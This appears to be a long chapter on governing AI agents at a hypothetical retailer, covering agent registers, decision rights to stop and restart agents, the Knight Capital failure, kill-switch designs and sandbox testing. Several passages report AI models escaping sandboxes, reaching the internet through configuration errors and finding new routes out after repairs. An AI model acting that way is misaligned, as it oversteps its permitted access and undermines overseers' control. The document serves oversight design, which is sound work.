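Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more permission than the purpose needs, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews it. They argue that an agent "stores the instruction, not the purpose", so it keeps running after the person who understood the purpose has left. Their precedents are the power of attorney, which gives a named person limited authority that the giver can take back, and the sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it.

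One line in the register can't hold all the detail that SC Media asks for, but the enforced limits contain that detail. Anyone can read the line and ask whether the job still exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues present no trial of the register, and three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their precedents show that expiry dates are workable in other fields, although there is usually more public warning before a law lapses by mistake than there would be with an agent.

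The right expiry period depends on how many renewals people can review carefully. In the large group with 50 agents, about six would lose their owners each year. If every agent expired annually and owners left at random times, an orphaned agent would run for about six months on average before it stopped. A 90-day expiry would cut that average to 45 days, but the group would handle about 200 renewals a year instead of 50. Linking the register to staff records is better still, because it can alert the accountable executive on the day an owner leaves. The expiry date then covers cases the records miss, such as an owner who stays at the company but stops paying attention to the agent.

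If renewals are frequent, approving them could easily become a habit, as it did with the permission requests that users of Anthropic's coding agent nearly always approved. The head of customer service should have to go through the plain-language list of permissions before she renews. She also needs a few weeks' warning before the renewal is due, since an agent that stops unexpectedly leaves customers waiting for refunds.

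Microsoft would attach the time limit to the permissions and keep the agent's identity stable. This works with the register and is probably the better way to build it. If the refund agent's permission to pay expires on 31 March, it can't issue refunds on 1 April, but its old account still links past payments to the right agent. Some agents, such as one that watches for intrusions, shouldn't stop abruptly. When that agent's authorisation expires, the company might refer the matter straight to the accountable executive and let the agent run for a few more days.

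### Marketing asks for goodwill credits

In February, the retailer's marketing department asks whether the refund agent could also give a $20 store credit to customers who seem unhappy. The credit would serve a different purpose from a refund, though the change looks small because the agent already reads complaints. It would give money away to keep a customer rather than return what she paid for a faulty order. The agent's written purpose doesn't cover this, and its credential can't create store credit.

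Marketing can ask for the change but can't approve it. The head of customer service decides whether to widen the agent's purpose, because she answers for what it does. She might let the agent send credits to customers with an open complaint, since that is close to its existing job. She would have good reason to refuse marketing's larger idea of having it search old complaints for customers who have stopped buying and send them credits too.

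Compliance has to check that idea in any case. The retailer collected those complaints to resolve them, and using them to win back customers may be a new purpose. For customers in the UK, the ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* lists the grounds on which a new use counts as compatible, including the person's consent. If compliance finds no lawful basis, the head of customer service cannot overrule it, however much marketing offers to pay.

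If she accepts the smaller version, the existing limits need to change. Store credit doesn't go back to a card, so the rule about targets doesn't protect against a thief who has taken over a customer's account. At 20 credits a minute, the agent could give away $24,000 an hour. Finance sets a daily cap of $2,000, or 100 credits, and charges the credits to marketing's budget. Engineering builds the cap, the identity team adds the new permission, and security tests both. The permission expires after 60 days.

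Cuneo and colleagues hold that expanding an agent's authority in any way needs a new decision. They define five levels of independence, from an agent that only retrieves information to one that coordinates broad tasks under supervision. The refund agent is at the fourth level, because it pays most refunds without individual approval. It could start at the third level for credits, with a person approving each one. A hundred approvals a day is manageable, and after 60 days the retailer would know how often people had rejected the agent's suggestions.

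If marketing still wants to reach former customers, it should propose a separate agent with its own purpose, credential and owner. The head of marketing would then answer for it. If the two department heads disagree about where one job ends and the other begins, the CTO decides.

### Central approval or local limits

The retailer could instead have a central team approve every limit. Such a team gains nothing from a generous refund policy, and it sees all the agents together, so it can notice limits that are sensible separately but dangerous in combination. For example, if one agent can read customers' addresses and another can email outside companies, neither agent's owner may realise that the two agents together can leak the addresses. Similarly, 50 agents that each stay within the CISO's threshold of $5,000 a minute could together spend up to $250,000 a minute.

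A central team also knows less about each job, and requests to it can pile up. If each of the 50 agents needed four changes a year and each request took three hours, the team would spend 600 hours a year on them. A large group can handle that workload, but the delays may do more harm than the extra work. A department that waits three weeks for a small change has a reason to ask for broad permissions the first time, or to build an agent without telling anyone.

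Letting each business unit set its own limits avoids the queue. The units know their work and can correct a bad limit the same day. But they benefit from broad permissions, while other departments may bear part of the harm. A sales manager with a target to meet would probably favour giving agents wide access from the start, as did some of the companies the ICO consulted, because context helps agents perform better.

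No study cited here compares failures under the two arrangements, so the choice depends on who has the knowledge and who has the incentive. Most companies do best when business units choose limits below a central ceiling, as the head of customer service already does under the CISO's standard. Central approval is worth the wait when an agent would gain a new kind of action, reach new personal data, connect to another company's systems or do something irreversible. The central team should also add up the spending limits across all agents and look for risky combinations, which no business unit can do alone.

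A small company has little need for a central team. At the retailer with 300 employees, the security manager could review each new agent in an afternoon. The owner-manager of a 15-person shop would write the agent's purpose and set the limits herself, then ask her technician whether the payment provider enforces them.

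## Assigning the authority to stop and restart

Even with all its limits in place, the refund agent can pay out $60,000 in a daytime hour. If those refunds are undeserved, someone has to stop the agent, and the retailer should decide beforehand who. It will usually need to name more than one person, because the person who notices a fault often can't stop the agent, and a third person may be better placed to decide when to restart it.

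### Five decision rights

A company must assign five decision rights. Some people may stop the agent on their own judgement, without asking anyone. Somebody must stop it when certain conditions hold, whatever they think of the alert. A person or software carries out the stop. Somebody may overrule a stop by declaring it a mistake and putting the agent back to work unchanged. Somebody approves a restart after a real or suspected fault by accepting that the repair is good enough.

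The retailer assigns them like this:

| Decision right | Who holds it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| May stop the agent | Engineers and security analysts on duty, customer service shift leaders, the finance director, the CISO and the CTO | They suspect a fault |
| Must stop it | The engineer on duty | She can't show within five minutes that an alert is false |
| Carries out the stop | The payment system, or the engineer on duty, or the payments provider if neither can | Automatically at a preset threshold, otherwise on request |
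| May overrule a stop | The CTO and the CISO together | Both have seen evidence that there was no fault |
| Approves a restart | The CTO, once the CISO confirms that the repair passed its tests | After any stop that nobody has overruled |

The head of IT operations, who runs the on-call rota, owns the stop control. She is accountable for whether it works, although somebody else will usually use it.

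Assigning only some of these rights causes problems. If a shift leader may stop the agent but only an engineer can revoke its credential, the shift leader needs the engineer's number, and the engineer needs to know to act on the call without debating it. If a dozen people may stop the agent but none of them is required to, each can wait for the others, as the participants in Darley and Latané's experiment did. One person per shift should therefore have the duty to stop the agent, however many others have permission.

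The CTO shares the power to overrule because they also promised to deliver the agent. If the CISO can't be reached at 2 a.m., the agent stays off until morning.

### Why stopping should be easier than restarting

Suppose engineers have botched a repair, and each of five managers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it sound. If any of the five can restart the agent alone, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If only one manager has the power, the chance is 10%. If two specific managers must both agree, it falls to 1%, although managers who read the same test report will probably make some of the same mistakes.

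By the same arithmetic, a large group is better for stopping the agent, because only one person has to notice the fault. A large group will also stop the agent needlessly more often. If each of five people has a 2% chance of doing so in a given month, the retailer has roughly a 10% chance of at least one false stop that month. It can usually correct a false stop within hours, but it may never recover money sent to a thief.

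Car factories have worked this way for decades. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the "andon cord" on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. Pulling the cord usually summons a team leader first, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Pulling it for a trivial reason therefore usually disrupts production very little, and the line still stops if the team leader never arrives.

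Staff need protection from punishment as much as they need permission to stop the agent. If a night engineer knows her manager will ask why she kept customers waiting, but not why she let the agent run for another ten minutes, she will let it run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to judge decisions by the information people had at the time, not by how things turned out. Under that rule, nobody would hold a false stop against the engineer if the alert looked credible. The retailer should also charge the cost of false stops to a central budget, because a department that pays for them will find ways to discourage them.

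### What delay costs, and what false stops cost

During the day, an agent that pays only undeserved refunds, at 20 a minute and $50 each, gives away $40,000 in 40 minutes. An automatic stop after two minutes would limit the loss to $2,000.

Those 40 minutes might consist of 10 before anyone looks at the alert, 5 to find out who may stop the agent, 20 waiting for a vice-president to approve it, and 5 to revoke the credential. Assigning the decision rights removes the middle 25 minutes, which saves $25,000 and requires no new software. At night, the $10,000 hourly cap limits the loss. If a fault began on the hour, the agent would reach the cap after ten minutes and could pay nothing more until the next hour, so the same 40-minute delay would cost $10,000.

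The objection to stopping quickly is that most alerts are false and stopping is expensive. Customers wait, staff work overtime on the backlog, and people who suffer too many pointless interruptions start to ignore alerts or switch them off. Suppose a false stop costs the retailer $5,000 and a missed fault costs $45,000, or 45 minutes of undeserved refunds. If *p* is the chance that the fault is real, stopping pays when

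*p* × $45,000 > (1 − *p*) × $5,000

which is true when *p* is above 10%. The retailer should therefore stop the agent even when the alert is probably false, and it can afford up to nine false stops for each real fault it catches. (If stopping costs $5,000 even when the fault is real, the threshold rises slightly, to 11%.)

The threshold depends heavily on the costs of a false stop and a missed fault. In the week before Christmas, a false stop might cost $45,000, and then stopping pays only if the fault is more likely than not. With the overnight cap, a missed fault might cost only $10,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. A company with tight limits can therefore wait for stronger evidence before stopping an agent. The objection is strongest for systems that people depend on for protection. Stopping an agent that blocks fraudulent payments lets the fraud through, so a company should have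 staff or simpler software ready to take over before it lets many people stop that agent.

The engineer can also investigate before she decides. If checking takes five minutes, waiting costs $5,000 if the fault is real, the same as stopping the agent for a false alarm, so she should check first unless the fault is probably real. If checking takes 30 minutes, waiting could cost $30,000, while a needless stop still costs $5,000, so she should stop the agent first if the chance of a real fault is above about 14%. This is why the retailer gives her five minutes. An agent that works more slowly or whose faults cost less could have a longer deadline.

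These estimates are too fine-grained for anyone to make at 2 a.m. The head of IT operations should make them in advance and turn them into a short list of triggers, so the engineer only has to recognise one.

### What AI rules require

MANAGE 2.4, a provision of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide published in 2023, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and make sure people understand it. The provision does not divide that responsibility into separate rights or mention restarting, so a company could meet it by naming one person.

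The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on stopping AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They probably don't cover an ordinary refund agent. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to make human oversight possible. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

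Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. If a company has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The duty to suspend falls on the company, which still has to choose an employee to carry it out. Neither article specifies which executive approves a restart.

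These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A company that waits for those dates will have run agents for years without legal pressure to decide who can stop them.

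### How trading firms divide the rights

Financial regulators faced a similar problem earlier, when firms began using software to trade shares faster than people could follow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and covers most of the five rights in more detail than the AI Act does.

Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders it has sent to a market. Cancelling these orders does not reverse completed trades, just as revoking the refund agent's credential does not recover money already paid. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

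Article 2 requires compliance staff to have, at all times, either direct access to the switch or contact with the people who do, as well as contact with those responsible for each algorithm. The contact option suits a department that may spot a legal problem but doesn't know what will break if trading stops. The retailer could copy it by giving its compliance officer the phone number of the engineer on duty and telling the engineer to act when she calls.

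The trader in charge of each algorithm monitors it as it trades, and so does someone from a risk function who does not report to that trader. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an event, and staff must start remedial action where necessary. Firms must also periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

Article 15 requires firms to count how many times a trading strategy has repeated and to disable the system automatically after a preset number. The system stays disabled until a designated member of staff re-enables it. The retailer could get its two-minute stop the same way, by having the payment system suspend the agent's credential after 40 refunds in a row for the same kettle. At 20 refunds a minute and $50 each, the agent would be stopped after two minutes and $2,000 in refunds.

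The strictest conditions apply to overruling the firm's controls. If the controls block an order that the firm still wants to send, the firm can let it through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function has to verify the exception and a designated individual has to authorise it, so here too it takes two people to let a blocked order through, while one person's mistake can stop the software.

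The regulation leaves each firm to write its own policy on when to use the kill switch. The rules show that regulators consider this division of rights practical for businesses that lose money by the second, but do not prove that firms stop faulty algorithms sooner.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a trading system malfunctioned and nobody disconnected it for about 45 minutes. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

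Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched on the old code. The old code no longer tracked when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

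Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the error and the system involved. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts or given anyone the job of acting on them, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw huge positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop trading. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible. Knight had no procedures for an emergency of this kind, and its technology team tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which triggered the old code there too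 and made the problem worse.

The system lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With a rule such as "disconnect first if positions exceed the limit and nobody can explain why", an engineer could have acted without understanding the fault, just by comparing the number on the screen with the limit.

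Other controls besides a better stop could have prevented the loss. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server, and it faulted Knight for lacking an automatic block on orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. Those controls might have saved more money than any human decision, since even five minutes of trading at the average rate of loss would have cost about $50 million. For software this fast, the main job is to set the automatic stop beforehand, while the people on duty handle whatever it misses.

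Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and to review those controls regularly. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements to him. His certificate mistakenly confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Despite these certifications, nobody had told Knight's engineers when to shut the system down.

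### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a new procedure meant to settle when staff have to stop an experiment. Its monitoring software now pages staff at any hour about the most serious alerts, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

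In June, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. But three teams share this duty, and each could leave it to the others. Making one named person on each shift responsible would be safer.

OpenAI also promised to clarify who decides on pausing or ending activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. The report does not name the people who will make these decisions. According to the report, OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. The company told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

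An incident in September tested the arrangement. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from its sandbox. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was a great improvement on the summer. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run then continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down by hand. OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

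The staff may have taken the software's failure to stop the run to mean that the run was acceptable. If so, responsibility had diffused between staff and software, much as it does between departments. OpenAI has not made clear whether this alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply. If it was, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. With a similar delay of two and a half hours, the refund agent would have paid out $150,000. A company that adds an automatic stop should therefore tell its staff that their duty doesn't change when the software does nothing.

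In November, OpenAI announced a system that addresses the technical half of the problem. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job still has permission before it produces any output. When a monitoring system or a researcher ends the job, Control Room refuses further requests. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh.

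This design does not depend on the research job responding to a stop command. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, which engineers call failing closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that this already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. A drawback of failing closed is that a fault in the central service causes a false stop for every job at once.

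CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to stop. In September that decision took far longer than 35 seconds. Letting the monitoring software give the command removes the wait in clear cases, but staff still have to decide the doubtful ones. OpenAI has not published how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether its thresholds are sensible.

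CIOL also notes that the surrounding research program may keep running after the model has stopped responding. Similarly, if the refund agent had already started a script to pay a list of 500 refunds, cutting off the language model would leave the script running. Revoking the payment credential would stop both from paying refunds, so the engineer on duty should do that first.

### Stopping one agent among thousands

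Some critics think a kill switch is wrong for a large company. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* argues that most large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down because one misbehaves would do more damage than the fault. The opinion article, by an executive at the data analysis software company ThoughtSpot, responds to the UK government's rejection of a proposed "kill switch" amendment to a cyber security bill.

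This is right about a single switch for everything. Suppose a false stop costs $5,000 per agent, or $250,000 for all 50 agents in the large group. Stopping them all to prevent one $45,000 fault would pay only if the fault were at least 85% likely. But if all 50 agents rely on the same model and the fault is in that model, the possible loss is also 50 times larger and the threshold returns to 10%.

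But a halt can be selective. The TechRadar article itself recommends revoking one agent's credentials and access without touching anything else, which is a kind of kill switch. MuleSoft's product lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios, and OpenAI's Control Room stops individual jobs. When trading firms asked ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, about kill switches, its *Kill functionality* (2017) allowed them to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to every system. But a single decision had to be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

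OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and ending the tests then could well have prevented it. The article therefore goes too far in claiming that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also refers to a "stop" button for high-risk systems, yet the article cites Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, as evidence that EU law does without a red button.

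A company can stop agents selectively only if it knows which one is causing the trouble. Knight's staff could not trace the positions in their mixed account, which is another reason to give each agent its own account.

A company can reserve larger stops for more senior staff. At the large group, a shift leader might suspend refunds for one product, and the engineer on duty might stop the whole refund agent. Only the CTO, the CISO or the deputies they each appoint for the night could stop all 50 agents. The engineer should start with the narrowest stop that she is confident covers the fault and ask for a wider one if the losses continue. If nobody can identify the source within a few minutes, the wider stop is probably worth the disruption.

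Some agents run on a supplier's computers, and only the supplier's help desk may be able to shut them down. The European trading regulation holds a firm fully responsible even when it buys or outsources its software. A retailer in this position should have a contract that sets a maximum time for the supplier to act. It should also have its own way to stop the agent, such as control of the payment account, that works when the help desk is closed.

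### Approving a restart

Before the CTO approves a restart, somebody has to explain what went wrong, and somebody other than the engineer who made the repair has to test it. It is harder to establish whether the repair also covers similar faults. In October 2011, about ten months before Knight's collapse, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat, without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. OpenAI's restart in July went wrong in a similar way, when the agents found another route out of the sandbox after engineers had blocked one.

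An engineer could correct the $200 limit in an hour after the retailer's agent paid two refunds on the same order, but that repair might be too narrow. The CTO should also ask whether the hourly cap contains the same mistake and whether other agents use the same code. If nobody knows, the agent can stay off for another day. That might cost more than a brief false stop, since staff have to handle all the refunds themselves, but the cost is predictable.

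A restart can be gradual. The European trading regulation requires firms to set limits on the number and value of orders before they deploy an algorithm, and the retailer can set similar limits when it restarts an agent. If it limits the refund agent to two refunds a minute for the first few hours, instead of 20, a fault that remained after the repair would cost at most $6,000 an hour instead of $60,000, assuming the usual average refund. The slower rate also lets an engineer compare each refund with the complaint behind it, which she could not do at full speed.

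When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the September pause, it also cut the models off from the internet, according to The Insider. This reduces the harm from a mistaken restart, so whoever approves a restart doesn't have to be certain that the repair fixed every flaw.

Small companies can also make stopping easier than restarting, even with fewer people. At the 15-person shop, every employee can have the payments provider's emergency number and permission to call it to have the account blocked. Only the owner-manager can ask the provider to unblock it, after her technician has checked what went wrong.

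## Assigning the upkeep of the sandbox

Blocking the refund agent's payments does not stop a script that has escaped its sandbox from reading customer records. The sandbox needs its own owner, whose job is mostly upkeep.

It is September, and the retailer's engineers installed the latest security patches on the sandbox yesterday. Security's last containment test, which checks whether a script can get out, was in January. The retailer connected the delivery service in March, and the language model's supplier has upgraded the model twice since then. Both upgrades arrived automatically under the same product name, so they did not trigger the test that security's procedure requires for a new model. The patching report shows no problems, but nobody at the retailer knows whether the sandbox can still contain a script.

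### Three ways a sandbox goes out of date

A sandbox goes out of date when its software has known flaws, its connections change, or the model inside becomes more capable than the one used in the last test.

Fixing known flaws is usually the job of the infrastructure team, which runs the servers, follows security bulletins and installs patches. Most companies already track this work, for example by counting overdue patches.

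The platform team is responsible for connections, since it links agents to tools, databases and outside services. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone changing a system without realising that it matters for security. Changes outside the organisation also matter. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator's account of its own faulty test environment, points out that people constantly register new web addresses, and one may match a fictional company in a test.

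At an AI developer, a model evaluation team tracks the model's abilities. At the retailer, one engineer does this by comparing models before a planned switch. Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, above all in software engineering, and that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. The assessment of a model can also change quickly. In August, a few days of tests on an upcoming model called Astra led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A refund agent needs far less hacking skill than Astra has, but the retailer's supplier may build its next model from a similar one.

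| Why the sandbox is out of date | Team that handles it | Usual remedy | Position at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | Infrastructure | Install the patch | Patched yesterday |
| Changed connections | Platform | Restrict or test the connection | Delivery service never tested |
| More capable model | Model evaluation | Repeat the containment test with the new model | Two upgrades since the last test |

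Yesterday's patches fixed known flaws. They did not address the delivery service, whose connection works as designed, and they don't show whether the upgraded model could find an unknown flaw. OpenAI's repairs in early July had the same limitation, since its agents got out again the day after the tests resumed.

A company also needs to test its repairs. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in July and August. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The patches may well work, but until someone tests them, an owner should record them as installed but unverified.

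### The owner and her duties

The head of platform engineering is a sensible owner for the retailer's sandbox. Her team makes the connections, which are the changes other departments are least likely to know about, and she can get patches installed through the CTO. But she has an incentive to treat new connections as safe, because other departments judge her team by how quickly it delivers them. Security should therefore keep running the containment tests.

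Raftari warns against giving security ownership only to the sandbox team when the sandbox also depends on shared identity, package, cloud and monitoring systems. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared service of this kind. The retailer can address this by making the owner responsible for an inventory of the sandbox's software, model version and credentials, every service that scripts can reach, and whatever those services can reach in turn.

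Other teams run those shared services and change them for their own reasons. The owner needs a rule requiring those teams to tell her before they make a change, and the power to disconnect a service whose team doesn't. Having fewer services to track also helps. Anthropic retired some shared internal services in a security effort that began in April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

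The owner also sets a maximum age for the last containment test. Some events should force a new test however recent the last one was:

- **A new model**, including an upgrade that the supplier makes without changing the product's name. Security repeats the full test, because a stronger model may get past any part of the boundary.
- **A new tool.** Security tests what the tool lets scripts do and which accounts it uses.
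- **A new connection**, or a change to a shared service. Security tests that route and anything reachable through it.
- **An incident**, including a near miss. Security repeats the full test and checks other sandboxes for similar faults.

A patch can change settings by accident, so each one should get a quick automated check. But requiring a full test each time would discourage engineers from patching promptly.

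Finally, the owner needs the right to close the sandbox without asking the department that uses it. At the retailer, closing it is less disruptive than stopping the agent, because the agent can still pay full refunds without running scripts. Staff would have to work out partial refunds by hand. After a fault, reopening the sandbox should need the same approval as restarting the agent.

### How often to test

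Suppose a full containment test costs the retailer $6,000, including the delay to other work. Suppose also that one unnoticed gap opens each year at a random time, and that each day it stays open brings a 0.1% chance of a breach costing $500,000. The expected loss is then $500 a day. If security tests every *T* days and always finds the gap, the gap stays open for *T*/2 days on average, so the yearly cost is

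$6,000 × 365/*T* + $500 × *T*/2

| Testing schedule | Cost of tests per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | $73,000 | $8,000 | $81,000 |
| Every 90 days | $24,000 | $23,000 | $47,000 |
| Every 365 days | $6,000 | $91,000 | $97,000 |
| Every 90 days, plus a $60 automated check each week that finds 70% of gaps | $27,000 | $8,000 | $35,000 |

With full tests alone, the total is lowest at an interval of about 94 days, so 90 days is a reasonable maximum age. The inputs are guesses, but the answer isn't very sensitive to them. Halving or doubling the interval raises the total by only about a quarter. If a breach cost four times as much, the best interval would be half as long.

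This calculation covers gaps that open without anyone noticing. A gap is much more likely after a known event such as a model upgrade, so there is little reason to wait for the next scheduled test. If a test costs $6,000 and an undetected gap would eventually cost $100,000, testing saves money on average whenever the chance that the upgrade opened a gap is above 6%.

The cheap weekly check saves more than it costs, even though it misses three gaps in ten. OpenAI is applying the same idea on a much larger scale. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, it concludes, "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." (An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no script can reach the customer database".) OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. Instead of examining one system at a time, they will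 look for weaknesses across software components, supporting services and configuration. OpenAI's existing security teams are making the first assessments, and the company wants to move towards agents that attack its defences continuously.

This was still largely a plan when OpenAI published it in August, and the report includes no testing schedule or results. A testing model may also miss the same flaws the engineers missed if they used a similar model to build the system. Still, software that tests every day will catch many ordinary mistakes sooner than staff who test every quarter, if a named person reads the results.

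An agent that tries to break out of a sandbox also needs to be contained. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. The exercise should run under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Testing the sandbox's boundary directly is more reliable than watching how agents behave in trial runs. At Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so a trial of 1,000 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of producing even one. Checking whether the environment could reach the internet would have found the open connection immediately.

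Anthropic's review of its sandboxes suggests that such checks should begin with connections and settings. The company searched records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. One company's review of itself can't establish how common each problem is, but connections and settings take little effort to check.

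Testing can also delay important work. After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The evaluations are meant to find dangerous abilities before release, so a long pause harms safety as well as business. A company that keeps its tests up to date should need fewer such pauses.

The overdue test at the retailer is easier to deal with. Security can do it in two days. If the owner sees a 50% chance that the delivery service or the upgrades opened a gap, leaving the sandbox open for those two days has an expected cost of $500. Closing it would cost perhaps $3,000 a day in overtime for staff working out partial refunds. She should order the test immediately and leave the sandbox open during the test, unless an alert suggests that a script has already got out. If security couldn't start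 for two months, the expected cost would rise to about $15,000, and it would be worth disconnecting the delivery service in the meantime.

She should also ask the supplier to give notice of model upgrades, or keep the agent on its current version until security has tested the next one. Otherwise the problem will recur at the next upgrade.

### Scoring a sandbox by its weakest layer

Patching has such a visible record that it can make the whole sandbox look better than it is. Raftari proposes a score that prevents this. He rates six layers of containment from 0 to 1: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. Scope is what the agent may do, identity covers its accounts and credentials, and response is how well staff can react. Overall assurance is then the lowest of the six ratings:

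*A* = min(*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*₆)

Suppose the retailer rates its sandbox 0.9 for scope, identity, storage and response, 0.8 for monitoring and 0.3 for the network, because nobody has tested the delivery service. The average is 0.78, which sounds respectable, but Raftari's score is 0.3. He suggests multiplying the six ratings instead if the layers fail roughly independently.

| Sandbox | Average | Weakest layer | Product |
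|---|---|---|---|
| As rated now | 0.78 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| After raising monitoring from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| After raising the network from 0.3 to 0.8 instead | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| All six layers at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

Scoring the sandbox by its weakest layer directs the owner's money to the right place. If the network is the weakest layer, the score doesn't rise until someone improves the network, whereas an average would rise if the owner bought better monitoring.

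Raftari calls the minimum conservative, but the last row shows that it isn't always. If each rating is the probability that a layer holds, and containment needs all six to hold, then six fairly good layers all hold only 53% of the time, which the minimum doesn't show. But both scores are too low when one layer backs up another. If a network with a 0.3 chance of stopping a script is backed by an independent filter with a 0.9 chance, at least one of them stops it 93% of the time.

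The ratings are a bigger problem. Raftari doesn't explain how to tell a 0.8 from a 0.9, and acknowledges that nobody has yet validated his framework. A company might do better to apply his rule to dates, which are harder to argue about. The sandbox's test age would be the time since its least recently tested layer was last tested, so a patch installed yesterday could not make a sandbox last tested in January look up to date.

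### When a supplier runs the sandbox

Many companies will rent a sandbox from a cloud provider or have an outside evaluator run one for them. The supplier can then do most of the upkeep, but someone at the company still has to check the sandbox's boundary.

SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) points out that a vendor can operate a control while its customer remains accountable for the outcome, and that the contract may divide the financial cost in yet another way. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) gives a reason why accountability tends to stay with the customer. It argues that a company can hand over a task completely only if it can check the results easily and also transfer responsibility for them. Otherwise the company should keep control of the evidence, review and approval. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but its argument fits the retailer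 well. Checking a boundary is fairly easy, but the retailer's own customers will complain to it if their records leak, whatever its contract with the supplier says.

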